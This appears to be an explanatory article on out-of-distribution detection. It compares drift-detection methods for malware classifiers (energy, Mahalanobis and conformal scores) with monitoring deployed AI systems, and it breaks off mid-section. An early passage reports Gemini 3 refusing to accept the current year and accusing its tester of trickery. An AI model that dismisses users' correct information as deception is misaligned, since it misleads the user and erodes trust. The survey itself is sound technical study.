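# Out-of-distribution detection in malware classifiers and in deployed AI systems: what transfers

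## What it means for an input to be unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a set of techniques for noticing when a machine-learning model receives an input unlike its training data, the fixed collection of examples it learned from. Statisticians picture these examples as draws from one distribution, in which some kinds of example are common, some rare and some absent. An input is in-distribution if it comes from that same distribution and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. Security researchers have worked on OOD detection for about ten years, because the programs their models classify keep changing and because malware writers deliberately change their malicious software.

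In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained malware detectors on Android apps from 2013 and 2014, then tested them on later ones. One detector, built with the common decision-tree method LightGBM, missed 1.74% of the malicious apps from months held back from those two years. On apps from 2018 to 2025, it missed 64.10% on average, though the rate varied widely from year to year. It raised no more false alarms than before.

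For a chat assistant, the new input can be as ordinary as today's date. Google's Gemini 3 was trained on text that ran only through 2024 and had no internet connection in early testing. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested it in 2025, it refused to accept the year and accused him of trickery, according to dig.watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. Like the malware detector, it treated something new as a case of something old. Malware teams have established remedies for the detector's kind of failure, and *Trident* (2026) notes that they often use OOD detection to choose which new samples to send to experts. Can methods that flag drifting malware also warn that a deployed AI system is receiving inputs unlike its training data?

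### How a malware classifier reads a program

Many malware classifiers use static features, which software can read from a program's file without running it. Haque and colleagues unpacked each Android app and listed the permissions it requests (location, internet access), the components and hardware it declares, its calls to sensitive system functions (API calls), and any web addresses written into the code. This gave 9.69 million possible features. They dropped those that hardly varied between apps, leaving each app represented by 4,561 yes-or-no values. The scheme comes from Drebin, a 2014 Android malware detector. *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* (2023) found it still competitive on newer apps, though models built on API calls did better.

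*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) represents each Windows program as a row of 2,568 numbers. These encode fields from the file's headers, counts of each byte value, matches for 76 telltale strings, details of the digital signature, and the warnings a parser gives when the file is malformed.

The correct labels come from antivirus products, after a delay. Joyce and colleagues used VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 products. They called a file benign if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared, and malicious if five or more unrelated products did. A detector learns to predict this two-way label, while a family classifier learns to predict which group of related malicious programs a file belongs to, which is much harder. Their family classifier chose among 2,358 families and was right 67.97% of the time.

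A row of features also loses context. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a request to read the phone's contacts, which is suspicious from a torch app but normal from a messaging app.

### Kinds of shift

Write x for the features of an input and y for its right answer. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pairing of the two, and it splits in two ways:

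P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

Distribution shift is any difference between training and use in P(x, y), the joint probability of an input x and an answer y. P(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the input. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives the usual definitions, including what has to stay fixed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. Barbero and colleagues give the example of API calls that become more or less frequent over the years. The same shift happens to a chat assistant if its users start dictating instead of typing, because the prompts lose their punctuation but the right replies don't change.

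Label shift is a change in how common each class is, P(y), while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. It occurs, for example, when malware becomes more prevalent but otherwise looks the same as before. It can also affect a safety classifier, a separate model that labels the prompts sent to a language model as safe or unsafe, if the unsafe share rises from 1% to 5% while the kinds of unsafe prompts stay the same.

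Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the right answer for a given input. Haque and colleagues found an example when they looked up old files again. Of the 21,359 apps from 2017 in their malware set, 1,108 (5.19%) now count as benign, though the files have not changed. For a chat assistant, "Who is Nvidia's chief executive?" is such an input. ABC News' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026) reports that Huang returned less than two weeks after resigning, so the right answer changed twice in that time. The date that Gemini 3 rejected is another example.

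Semantic shift occurs when a model receives inputs that belong to none of the classes in its training data. For example, a malware family classifier might receive a sample from a new family, or a model that sorts customers' emails into billing, delivery and returns might receive a job application. A chat assistant has no list of classes, so it is much less clear what a new class would be.

The names for kinds of shift vary widely between authors. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, treat concept shift and semantic shift as the same thing, and give the example of a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. *Frouros* (2022), a software library for detecting drift, uses "label drift" to mean a change in P(y), while *FARM* (2026) uses it to mean the arrival of new malware families. Security papers mostly avoid the problem by calling every kind of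 shift over time "concept drift". Barbero and colleagues defend this usage, arguing that it can be extremely difficult to tell how much of a model's error each kind of shift causes.

Researchers disagree about what changes when malware drifts. *Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift* (2023) holds that drift affects only the inputs. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, hold that the main driver is a changing relation between features and labels. The answer depends largely on the features. If a new family shows a combination of features that no earlier program had, the distribution of inputs, P(x), has changed, and a method that examines x may detect the change. Barbero and colleagues describe the other possibility, a new family whose features are indistinguishable from those of benign apps. In that case the relation between features and labels, P(y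 | x), has changed, and no score computed from x alone can identify the new programs.

### From logits to an alarm

A classifier typically produces one raw number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With logits of 1.0 for benign and 3.0 for malicious, the exponentials are 2.72 and 20.09, and the probabilities come to 0.119 and 0.881.

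An OOD detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the top class. Another, the energy score, uses the overall size of the logits. The table below shows one minus the MSP for ten invented programs, so a higher score is more suspicious. "Familiar" programs come from the same distribution as the training data, and "new" ones do not.

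| Program | Origin | Truth | Logits (benign, malicious) | Top class and probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, calculator | familiar | benign | 5.1, 0.1 | benign 0.993 | 0.007 |
| B, known trojan | familiar | malicious | 0.4, 4.4 | malicious 0.982 | 0.018 |
| C, notes app | familiar | benign | 3.6, 0.6 | benign 0.953 | 0.047 |
| D, known spyware | familiar | malicious | 1.0, 3.0 | malicious 0.881 | 0.119 |
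| E, torch app that steals contacts | familiar | malicious | 1.3, 0.8 | benign 0.622 | 0.378 |
| F, fitness app | new | benign | 0.9, 0.7 | benign 0.550 | 0.450 |
| G, game with a new advertising library | new | benign | 0.5, 0.9 | malicious 0.599 | 0.401 |
| H, photo editor | new | benign | 1.9, 0.9 | benign 0.731 | 0.269 |
| I, ransomware from a new family | new | malicious | 0.3, 1.8 | malicious 0.818 | 0.182 |
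| J, banking trojan from a new family | new | malicious | 4.9, 0.4 | benign 0.989 | 0.011 |

With the threshold at 0.15, the system flags four of the five new programs (F, G, H and I) and one familiar one (E). A different threshold would change the balance between detections and false alarms, so researchers usually report the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. It is the chance that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random in-distribution one, and random guessing gives 0.5. Pairing each of the five new programs with each of the five familiar ones makes 25 pairs. F and G outscore all five familiar programs, H and I outscore four each, and J outscores only A. The new program therefore scores higher in 19 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.76.

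The false positive rate at 95% detection is a harsher measure. It is the share of familiar inputs the system flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the OOD inputs. With only five new programs, 95% means all of them, including J, so the threshold has to drop to 0.011. The system then also flags four of the five familiar programs, so a single new input on which the classifier is confident is enough to raise the false positive rate to 80%.

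Some papers use nearly the same name for the reverse measure. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) set the threshold to accept 95% of the familiar inputs and count the OOD inputs that are also accepted, which would be three of five in the table. Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which inputs are new, and that information isn't available in deployment. A threshold chosen using one kind of new input may also work badly on another.

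### One input or a batch of them

A detector can score each input before the model acts on it, or it can compare a batch of recent inputs with a batch of training data. The two methods catch different things. Suppose the unsafe share of the safety classifier's traffic rises from 1% to 5%. Each prompt on its own still looks like something from the training data, but a thousand prompts would now include about 50 unsafe ones, far more than the expected 10, give or take 3. Scoring inputs individually can catch one very strange program among ten thousand ordinary ones, which a batch comparison can miss because that program hardly changes any average.

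One common batch test, which *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) applies to malware, is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a function k that measures how similar two inputs are. For inputs a from one batch and b from the other,

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 E[k(a, b)]

where E stands for the average over pairs. If inputs resemble others in their own batch more than they resemble those in the other batch, the value rises above zero.

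Testing for a change in the inputs is useful because it doesn't require true labels. Monitoring the error rate would be more direct, but *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out that this requires immediate access to true labels, which arrive with significant delay in malware detection. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) therefore treats a change in the inputs as an early sign that accuracy may be about to fall, though the sign is imperfect. Alam and colleagues measured how far each month's apps had moved from the training data in two Android datasets, Drebin and APIGraph. The shift was larger in Drebin, but the drop in accuracy tracked the distance more consistently in APIGraph.

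### Unfamiliar, wrong and harmful

People can easily confuse whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data, whether the model will misclassify it, and whether it is harmful. In the table, program I is new and harmful, and the classifier gets it right. Program G is new and harmless, and the classifier gets it wrong. Program E, the torch app, is a familiar kind of program, but it is harmful and the classifier gets it wrong.

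Models often handle new inputs well. Joyce and colleagues tested their detector on 2,709 files from 75 malware families missing from its training data, mixed with 303,000 benign files. It scored 0.8992 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well it ranked malicious files above benign ones. They read this as a clear decline, since the same kind of measure was above 0.99 on their ordinary test set. But half of that set was malware, compared with less than 1% of this one, and a smaller share of malware lowers the score by itself. Random guessing would have scored about 0.009, so the detector must have recognised a large part of the malware from the new families.

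A model can also make errors on inputs that resemble its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a rare traffic sign that the model fails to learn even though it appears in the training images. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) explains that predicting such errors is a separate task from detecting novelty, even though researchers use many of the same scores for both. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection generally fell short at catching a model's own mistakes.

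Li and colleagues also argue that a score built on a classifier's confidence measures whether the model is unsure which of its known classes applies, not whether the input is novel. They compared familiar photographs that show several objects, so that more than one label is correct, with photographs of things outside the model's classes. The score separated the two groups with an AUROC of only around 0.6, because the model was unsure about both. A model can also be confident about an unfamiliar input. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs may be sure that an airplane is one of the two if the airplane shares whatever feature separates them.

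Whether an input is harmful is a separate question from whether it is unlike the training data. A malware classifier is trained to predict harm, because harm is its label, but the OOD score doesn't measure it. A chat assistant has no such label built in. A request for help with a nerve agent can be written in ordinary English, so there is no reason to expect a novelty score to flag it, even if the assistant correctly refuses it. The score might well flag a question about baking bread written in a dialect missing from the training data.

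## Softmax confidence and energy scores on image classifiers

Researchers developed the best-known OOD scores mainly on images rather than malware. Most experiments use public collections of labelled photographs, such as CIFAR-10 (ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks), CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and ImageNet-1k (a thousand). Researchers usually train a classifier on one collection, show it pictures from another, and check whether the score separates the two.

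### Maximum softmax probability

The term "out-of-distribution detection" comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, according to the survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). They proposed using MSP as the score:

MSP(x) = max_k p(class k | x) = max_k exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

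A low maximum softmax probability (MSP) counts as a warning. The method works on any trained classifier and needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs. On images and text, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested whether a low MSP identifies the classifier's own mistakes and whether it identifies inputs from a different source. On speech, they tested only the second.

MSP detected both mistakes and out-of-distribution inputs fairly well. For mistakes, the AUROC was 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. For detecting scene photographs from another collection with a CIFAR-10 classifier, it was 0.95. The results on text varied more. The AUROC was 0.75 for a classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics and given posts on five others. It was only 0.61 for a part-of-speech tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal and given weblogs, whose style is close to newspaper writing.

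The probabilities didn't reliably show how often the classifier was right. Given random noise, the digit classifier assigned its top digit a probability of 91% on average. MSP still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually scored higher. MSP is therefore useful for ranking inputs, but an MSP of 91% doesn't mean that the input is probably familiar.

Two of the speech experiments give an early hint that MSP detects unfamiliar inputs better when they cause the network to make errors. In the first, background noise more than doubled the network's transcription errors, and MSP separated noisy recordings from clean ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98 to 1.00). The second used a different network, whose error rate was barely higher on noisy recordings (30.43%) than on the ordinary test set (29.69%). The AUROC then fell as low as 0.68, for restaurant noise,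 although the recordings were just as unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel raised the average AUROC from 0.80 to 0.97 by adding a component that reconstructs the input and is trained to recognise artificially added noise. They also warned that results from images alone might not transfer to other kinds of data.

### Deriving the energy score

The softmax function depends only on the differences between logits. If a two-class classifier gives one input logits of (10, 0) and another (2, −8), the difference is 10 in both cases, so both inputs have a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.99995. If familiar inputs tend to produce large logits, MSP loses information that could help distinguish them from unfamiliar ones.

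Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it. They started from energy-based models, which give every pairing of an input x and a label y a number E(x, y), lower for pairings that fit well. These numbers become probabilities through

p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Σ_j exp(−E(x, j))

This is the softmax formula if the energy of a pairing is minus its logit, E(x, y) = −z_y. The denominator then becomes the sum of exp(z_j), and the energy of the input as a whole is minus the logarithm of that sum:

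E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Higher energy suggests a less familiar input. The two inputs above have energies of about −10 and −2, so the score separates them even though MSP can't. (On a malware detector with a single output, the same formula just gives that output with its sign reversed.)

Taking the logarithm of MSP shows how the two scores are related:

log MSP(x) = z_max + E(x)

Familiar inputs tend to have a high largest logit z_max and a low energy, and these partly cancel out in MSP. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with one picture from CIFAR-10 and one from SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. A CIFAR-10 classifier gave them MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

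Energy scores can't distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones when both produce similarly large logits. In the table of ten invented programs, the banking trojan J has logits (4.9, 0.4) and an energy of −4.91, which is lower than that of four of the five familiar programs. Ranking all ten by energy gives an AUROC of 0.76, the same as ranking them by MSP.

### Training does not fix the energy

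Liu and colleagues argue that energy is a better foundation than MSP because it is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, meaning how common such inputs are in the training distribution. Their reasoning is that training pushes down the energy of familiar inputs. But the standard training objective, the cross-entropy loss, doesn't determine the energy. For an input whose right answer is y, the loss is

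L = −log p(y | x) = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Adding any amount c(x) to all the logits of an input lowers the first term by c(x) and raises the second by c(x). The loss and the class probabilities stay the same, but the energy changes from E(x) to E(x) − c(x). *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) proves this for a constant shift, and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) describes a training method that tries to limit the problem by constraining how much the logits vary.

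The amount c(x) can vary with the input. Choosing c(x) = E(x) produces a classifier with zero energy for every input but the same predictions and loss as the original. The original's energy score might be very informative, while the new classifier's is useless, but the loss does not favor either classifier.

It helps to split the energy into two parts. If m(x) is the average of the logits, then

E(x) = −m(x) − log Σ_j exp(z_j − m(x))

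The second part depends only on the gaps between logits, which the class probabilities already determine. The only new information is the average logit, m(x), which the loss does not constrain. In the example with logits (10, 0) and (2, −8), the averages are 5 and −3, which accounts for the whole difference of 8 in energy. If the average were the same for every input, a two-class classifier's energy would rank inputs exactly as MSP does.

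So if m(x) separates familiar inputs from new ones, the reason must be something else, such as the network's architecture, its starting weights or a penalty on large weights. The separation can be real and useful, but it isn't guaranteed to hold on another network or another kind of data. *TriScore* (2026) points out a further problem: some classes get larger logits than others on familiar data even when the evidence is no stronger. Its version of the energy score first subtracts each class's average logit.

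### Mahalanobis distance and the CIFAR-10 results

The third common score uses the network's internal features, usually the numbers in the last layer before the logits. These are learned by the network, unlike the permissions and API calls that malware researchers list by hand. The Mahalanobis score, which Lee and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2018, measures how far an input's features h(x) lie from the nearest class average μ_c:

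d²(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. It scales the distance relative to the features' usual variation. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another, independent of it, has a standard deviation of 10. A value 5 units from the average adds 25 to d² for the first feature but only 0.25 for the second.

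Liu and colleagues compared the three scores on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using six other image collections as OOD inputs. The table gives the miss rate (the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones) and then the AUROC, both as percentages.

| OOD images | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.3 / 88.5 | 52.8 / 85.2 | 15.0 / 97.3 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 48.5 / 91.9 | 35.6 / 91.0 | 12.9 / 97.6 |
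| Places365 (scenes) | 59.5 / 88.2 | 40.1 / 89.9 | 68.6 / 84.6 |
| LSUN, cropped (scenes) | 30.8 / 95.7 | 8.3 / 98.4 | 39.2 / 94.2 |
| LSUN, resized (scenes) | 52.2 / 91.4 | 27.6 / 94.2 | 42.6 / 93.2 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 56.0 / 89.8 | 33.7 / 92.6 | 44.2 / 92.7 |
| Average | 51.0 / 90.9 | 33.0 / 91.9 | 37.1 / 93.3 |

The paper's headline result is that the energy score cut the average miss rate by 18 percentage points compared with MSP. AUROC rose by only one point, and on Textures and SVHN it was lower than for MSP. Mahalanobis distance was far better than either on those two datasets but the worst of the three on Places365. When the familiar images came from CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis distance also had the lowest average miss rate (54.0%, against 73.6% for energy and 80.4% for MSP).

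*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) found similar inconsistency when it compared MSP, Mahalanobis distance and a variant of MSP called ODIN on 16 pairings of familiar and OOD image collections. No method performed best on all of them. MSP beat Mahalanobis distance on only two pairings with the full training data but on nine with a tenth of it, probably because Mahalanobis distance uses a covariance matrix that takes many examples to estimate well.

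They also built two small artificial datasets to show why neither approach can be best everywhere. In the first, the new points lie far from both the training data and the boundary between the classes. A distance score detects all of them, but MSP has an AUROC of 0 because the classifier is more confident about every new point than about any familiar one. In the second, the new points lie close to the class boundary, near a few stray training examples. Here MSP has an AUROC of 1.0, compared with 0.325 for the distance score.

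### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues argue that a better formula won't solve the problem, because a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. They trained a network to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Almost any sign of an animal is enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, and dogs have those signs too.

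To see whether this also happens with many classes, Li and colleagues tested an "oracle" detector on four networks trained on ImageNet. The oracle was a linear classifier trained on the networks' features for both familiar and OOD images, then tested on new examples of each. A real detector would have no OOD images to train on. On the harder OOD collections, even the oracle couldn't separate the two groups cleanly. Li and colleagues call its remaining error irreducible for any score based on those features. That claim is slightly too strong, since a non-linear oracle might have done better, but an ordinary score has much less information to work with than the oracle did.

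A second source of error in the same experiment was that most directions in the feature space are irrelevant to any particular kind of novelty and add noise to the distance. When Li and colleagues used the OOD images to pick a small set of useful directions, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the thousand, made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. Choosing the right directions therefore requires knowing what kind of new input will arrive.

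Another problem with scores based on logits, as described earlier, is that they measure uncertainty about the label rather than how unfamiliar the input is. The probabilities p(y | x) compare the known classes for a given input, but don't measure how common that input is. More training data doesn't fix this. If a photograph of a desk shows both a keyboard and a mouse, a classifier is right to split its probability between them, however many desks were in its training data. Conversely, ImageNet classifiers were often very confident about close-ups of striped patterns, which belong to none of their classes, and the logit-based scores did about as well as guessing at detecting them.

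Some researchers try to isolate the uncertainty that comes from having too little data, for instance by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. Li and colleagues argue that this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even though new kinds of input still exist. They tested this on a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks that included an estimate of the uncertainty in its weights. The classifier became worse at detecting OOD images as they added more training images of these three classes.

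Estimating the density of the inputs, p(x), wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Li and colleagues give an example in which the input is a single number. Familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and OOD values follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A detector based on the exact density of the familiar values flags anything far from 0 in either direction, giving an AUROC of 0.855. Flagging only large values gives 0.921, because the OOD values lie mostly to the right. This second detector models the familiar data less accurately, and choosing it requires knowing where the OOD values lie. So even if energy did track density, as Liu and colleagues hoped, it would not always be the best score.

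### Larger models and training with outliers

Bigger networks trained on more varied data detect novelty better. In Li and colleagues' tests with ImageNet-OOD, energy had a miss rate of 84.5% on ResNet-18, a small network, and 46.9% on ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large one pretrained on images from across the internet. For MSP, the miss rate fell from 83.2% to 56.2%. But the oracle's error on the largest network was still above 5%, and the best ordinary score did much worse than the oracle.

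Part of the gain from pretraining can arise because the "new" classes were already in the pretraining data. Some of the networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures. Their detection scores rose sharply, while their accuracy on the familiar classes hardly changed. The gain is useful if the same kinds of objects appear in deployment, but it is little evidence of how well the networks would detect objects that were in neither collection.

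Another remedy is outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018. During training, the classifier also receives a large set of unrelated images, and the loss rewards it for spreading its probability evenly over the classes on those images. Liu and colleagues developed a version for energy, which adds the following penalty to the loss:

max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

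For CIFAR-10, the loss penalizes a familiar image if its energy is above m_in = −23 and an outlier if its energy is below m_out = −5. Unlike cross-entropy, this penalty changes when every logit shifts by the same amount, so it trains the quantity that the score uses. The average miss rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 33.0% to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for ordinary outlier exposure.

How far such gains extend depends on the outliers used in training. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved detection on most of their test collections, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs they had used as outliers. They also trained a classifier of keyboards and porcupines with an extra "other" class, using cups and skyscrapers as examples. It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to the known classes.

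Outlier exposure can also make a classifier worse at handling harmless changes. In Li and colleagues' experiment, it reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered or differently sourced pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Liu and colleagues reported an error rate of 4.9% after their energy training, compared with 5.2% before, but they measured this on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. Someone running a classifier in a changing environment usually wants it to still recognize a truck in a blurry photograph, so the lost accuracy could easily outweigh the benefit.

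### Catching errors instead of novelty

One reply to these criticisms is that a monitor doesn't need to recognise novel inputs as long as it catches the model's errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues made this case in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), before Li and colleagues published their paper. They define a model's scope as the inputs it gets right, and argue that researchers should judge a monitor by how well it rejects everything outside that scope.

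They argue, in part, that "out-of-distribution" has no clear boundary. When they brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. These figures don't show at which step the images become OOD. It is much clearer whether the classifier got a particular image right, at least when the right label is known.

They then asked how much a perfect OOD detector would help, which they could simulate because they knew which images were OOD. They tested two network designs, each with 27 combinations of familiar and OOD images, for a total of 54 scenarios. The OOD images showed new classes, had been changed in ways such as blurring, or contained small alterations designed to fool the classifier. Even when the OOD images came from new classes, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the classifier's errors in the median scenario, because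 the rest were on familiar images. With the other two kinds of OOD image, it caught a smaller share and also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

The 93% figure depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy and the mix of images. Suppose a classifier gets 24% of familiar images wrong, about the error rate of Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, and half of all images come from new classes. Out of every 200 images, it must misclassify all 100 from new classes, and it also misclassifies 24 of the 100 familiar ones. A perfect OOD detector would catch 100 of these 124 errors, or 81%. If new classes are rare, as they might be in ordinary use, the detector would catch a much smaller share.

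Guérin and colleagues compared six monitoring methods, including MSP, energy and Mahalanobis distance, and found that the methods ranked differently at catching classifier errors than at detecting OOD images. Outside-the-Box, which flags any input whose features fall outside the ranges seen in training, caught the largest share of errors but not of OOD images.

MSP is a sensible score for catching errors, since a classifier that is unsure between two known labels is more likely to be wrong. But if a classifier trained without dogs confidently labels a dog as a cat, a monitor that relies on the same features will probably miss it, whether the goal is to detect errors or novel inputs.

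### How the scores compare in 2026

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from mistakes in ImageNet. An earlier project had rechecked ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a label. Annotators examined these with help from image search and AI models, and found 655 that clearly show something outside ImageNet's thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

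Earlier tests took their OOD images from other collections, so a score could succeed by detecting differences in how people had gathered or processed the pictures. This test largely avoids that problem. The researchers tried 21 scores on eight classifiers, and this table shows the miss rates, in percent, for four of the classifiers. The last column shows results for a refined version of Mahalanobis distance that rescales all feature vectors to the same length and compares the distance to each class with the distance to the training data as a whole.

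| Classifier | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Refined Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 85.8 | 88.9 | 91.0 | 80.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.3 | 74.5 | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| EVA02-L | 70.5 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| DINOv3-7B | 80.2 | 70.8 | 93.0 | 64.4 |

The 64.4% in the bottom row is the best result for any combination of the 21 scores and eight classifiers. Energy had a lower miss rate than MSP on seven of the eight classifiers, but a higher AUROC on only three. Some version of Mahalanobis distance came first on six of the eight, usually by a small margin. The original version is much less dependable, as its 93.0% on DINOv3-7B shows. *CORE* (2026) also finds that logit-based scores are the most consistent across network designs, and attributes the trouble with Mahalanobis distance to estimating the covariance of many features. According to *MahaVar* (2026), rescaling the features helps because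 it brings them closer to the bell-shaped distributions the formula assumes.

These 655 images are unusually hard because people mistook each one for a member of one of the thousand classes when they first labelled the collection. On NINCO, an easier test, the best score for EVA02-L missed only 16.9%. But a classifier is likely to mislabel a new input with confidence when that input closely resembles a known class.

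Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images with text, which can compare a picture with the names of the thousand classes and with a second list of names for things outside them. The average miss rate fell to 13.8% when the second list contained the correct names of the new objects. It was 58.6% with near relatives of each class suggested by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, and 74.6% with a general list of dictionary words. The models' features held most of the information needed to tell the new objects apart, much as Li and colleagues had found with their oracle, but using it well required knowing in advance what the new objects would be.

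## Transcendent: rejecting unfamiliar Android apps

Malware analysts don't know what the next malware family will look like, and they can't inspect every new app by hand. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley et al., 2025) cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to the Google Play Store, while an average company can review about 80 samples a day. Software therefore has to label nearly all of them. In selective classification, the classifier declines to label the apps it is most likely to get wrong. The security team quarantines those apps until an analyst or a slower automatic test has examined them, and can then use the resulting labels to retrain the classifier.

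*Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) proposed a statistical rule for choosing which predictions to reject. Security teams usually retrained a classifier only after it had started to perform poorly, and the rule was meant to warn them earlier. Jordaney and colleagues tested it on Android and Windows malware. Barbero and colleagues then developed a faster version called Transcendent, worked out how it relates to statistical theory, and tested it on five years of Android apps. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) still cites both as the main examples of classification with rejection under drift.

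### From a strangeness score to quarantine

Transcendent works on top of an existing classifier. It needs a nonconformity measure, which is a function that gives each app z a number for how different it is from a collection B of earlier apps:

α = A(B, z)

A higher α means the app is stranger. For a classifier made of many decision trees that vote, α could be the share of trees whose vote differs from the verdict. Barbero and colleagues mainly used Drebin's classifier, a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places a flat boundary between benign and malicious apps. They set α to the negative of the app's distance from this boundary, so the strangest apps are those closest to it.

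An α of −0.3 means little on its own. Transcendent compares it with the values for calibration apps, which have known labels and which the classifier did not see in training. It makes a separate comparison for each class y, and the result is a p-value, the share of that class's calibration apps that are at least as strange as the new app:

p_y = (number of calibration apps in class y with α_i ≥ α) / (number of calibration apps in class y)

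Suppose the classifier labels a new app malicious. Of 100 malicious calibration apps, 4 are at least as strange as the new one, so the p-value for malicious is 0.04. Of 100 benign calibration apps, 1 is at least as strange, so the p-value for benign is 0.01.

Credibility is the p-value of the class that the classifier chose, here 0.04. Confidence is one minus the highest p-value among the other classes, here 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. The high confidence means only that the app would be a very unusual benign app. The low credibility means that it would be an unusual malicious app too, so it resembles neither class. Ordinary class probabilities can't show this, because they have to add up to one. If the two p-values were rescaled to add up to one, the malicious class would get a probability of 0.8.

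The last step is to compare the credibility with a threshold for the predicted class. A threshold of 0.10 for malicious verdicts would send the example app to quarantine, while a threshold of 0.03 would let the verdict stand. Barbero and colleagues chose the thresholds by trying random pairs on the calibration apps. They kept the pair with the highest F1 on accepted apps, provided that it rejected less than 15% of all apps. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of malware that the classifier detects:

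F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In their data, a 15% rejection rate comes to about 20 apps a day, which is well within an average company's capacity.

How well the method works depends heavily on α. If α is distance from the boundary, the method shares MSP's weakness on unfamiliar apps that lie far from the boundary, such as the banking trojan J in the earlier table of invented programs. J's logits favour benign by 4.5, compared with 5.0 and 3.0 for the two familiar benign programs. If those two were the calibration set, the one with 3.0 would be at least as strange as J, so J would get a credibility of 0.5.

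### Cheaper ways to calibrate

The calibration apps have to be new to the classifier because classifiers are usually more confident about apps from their training data. Transcendent left out one app, retrained the classifier on all the others, and repeated this for every app in the training set. One round of training took about ten minutes, and Barbero and colleagues estimated that the whole procedure would take 1.9 years of processor time.

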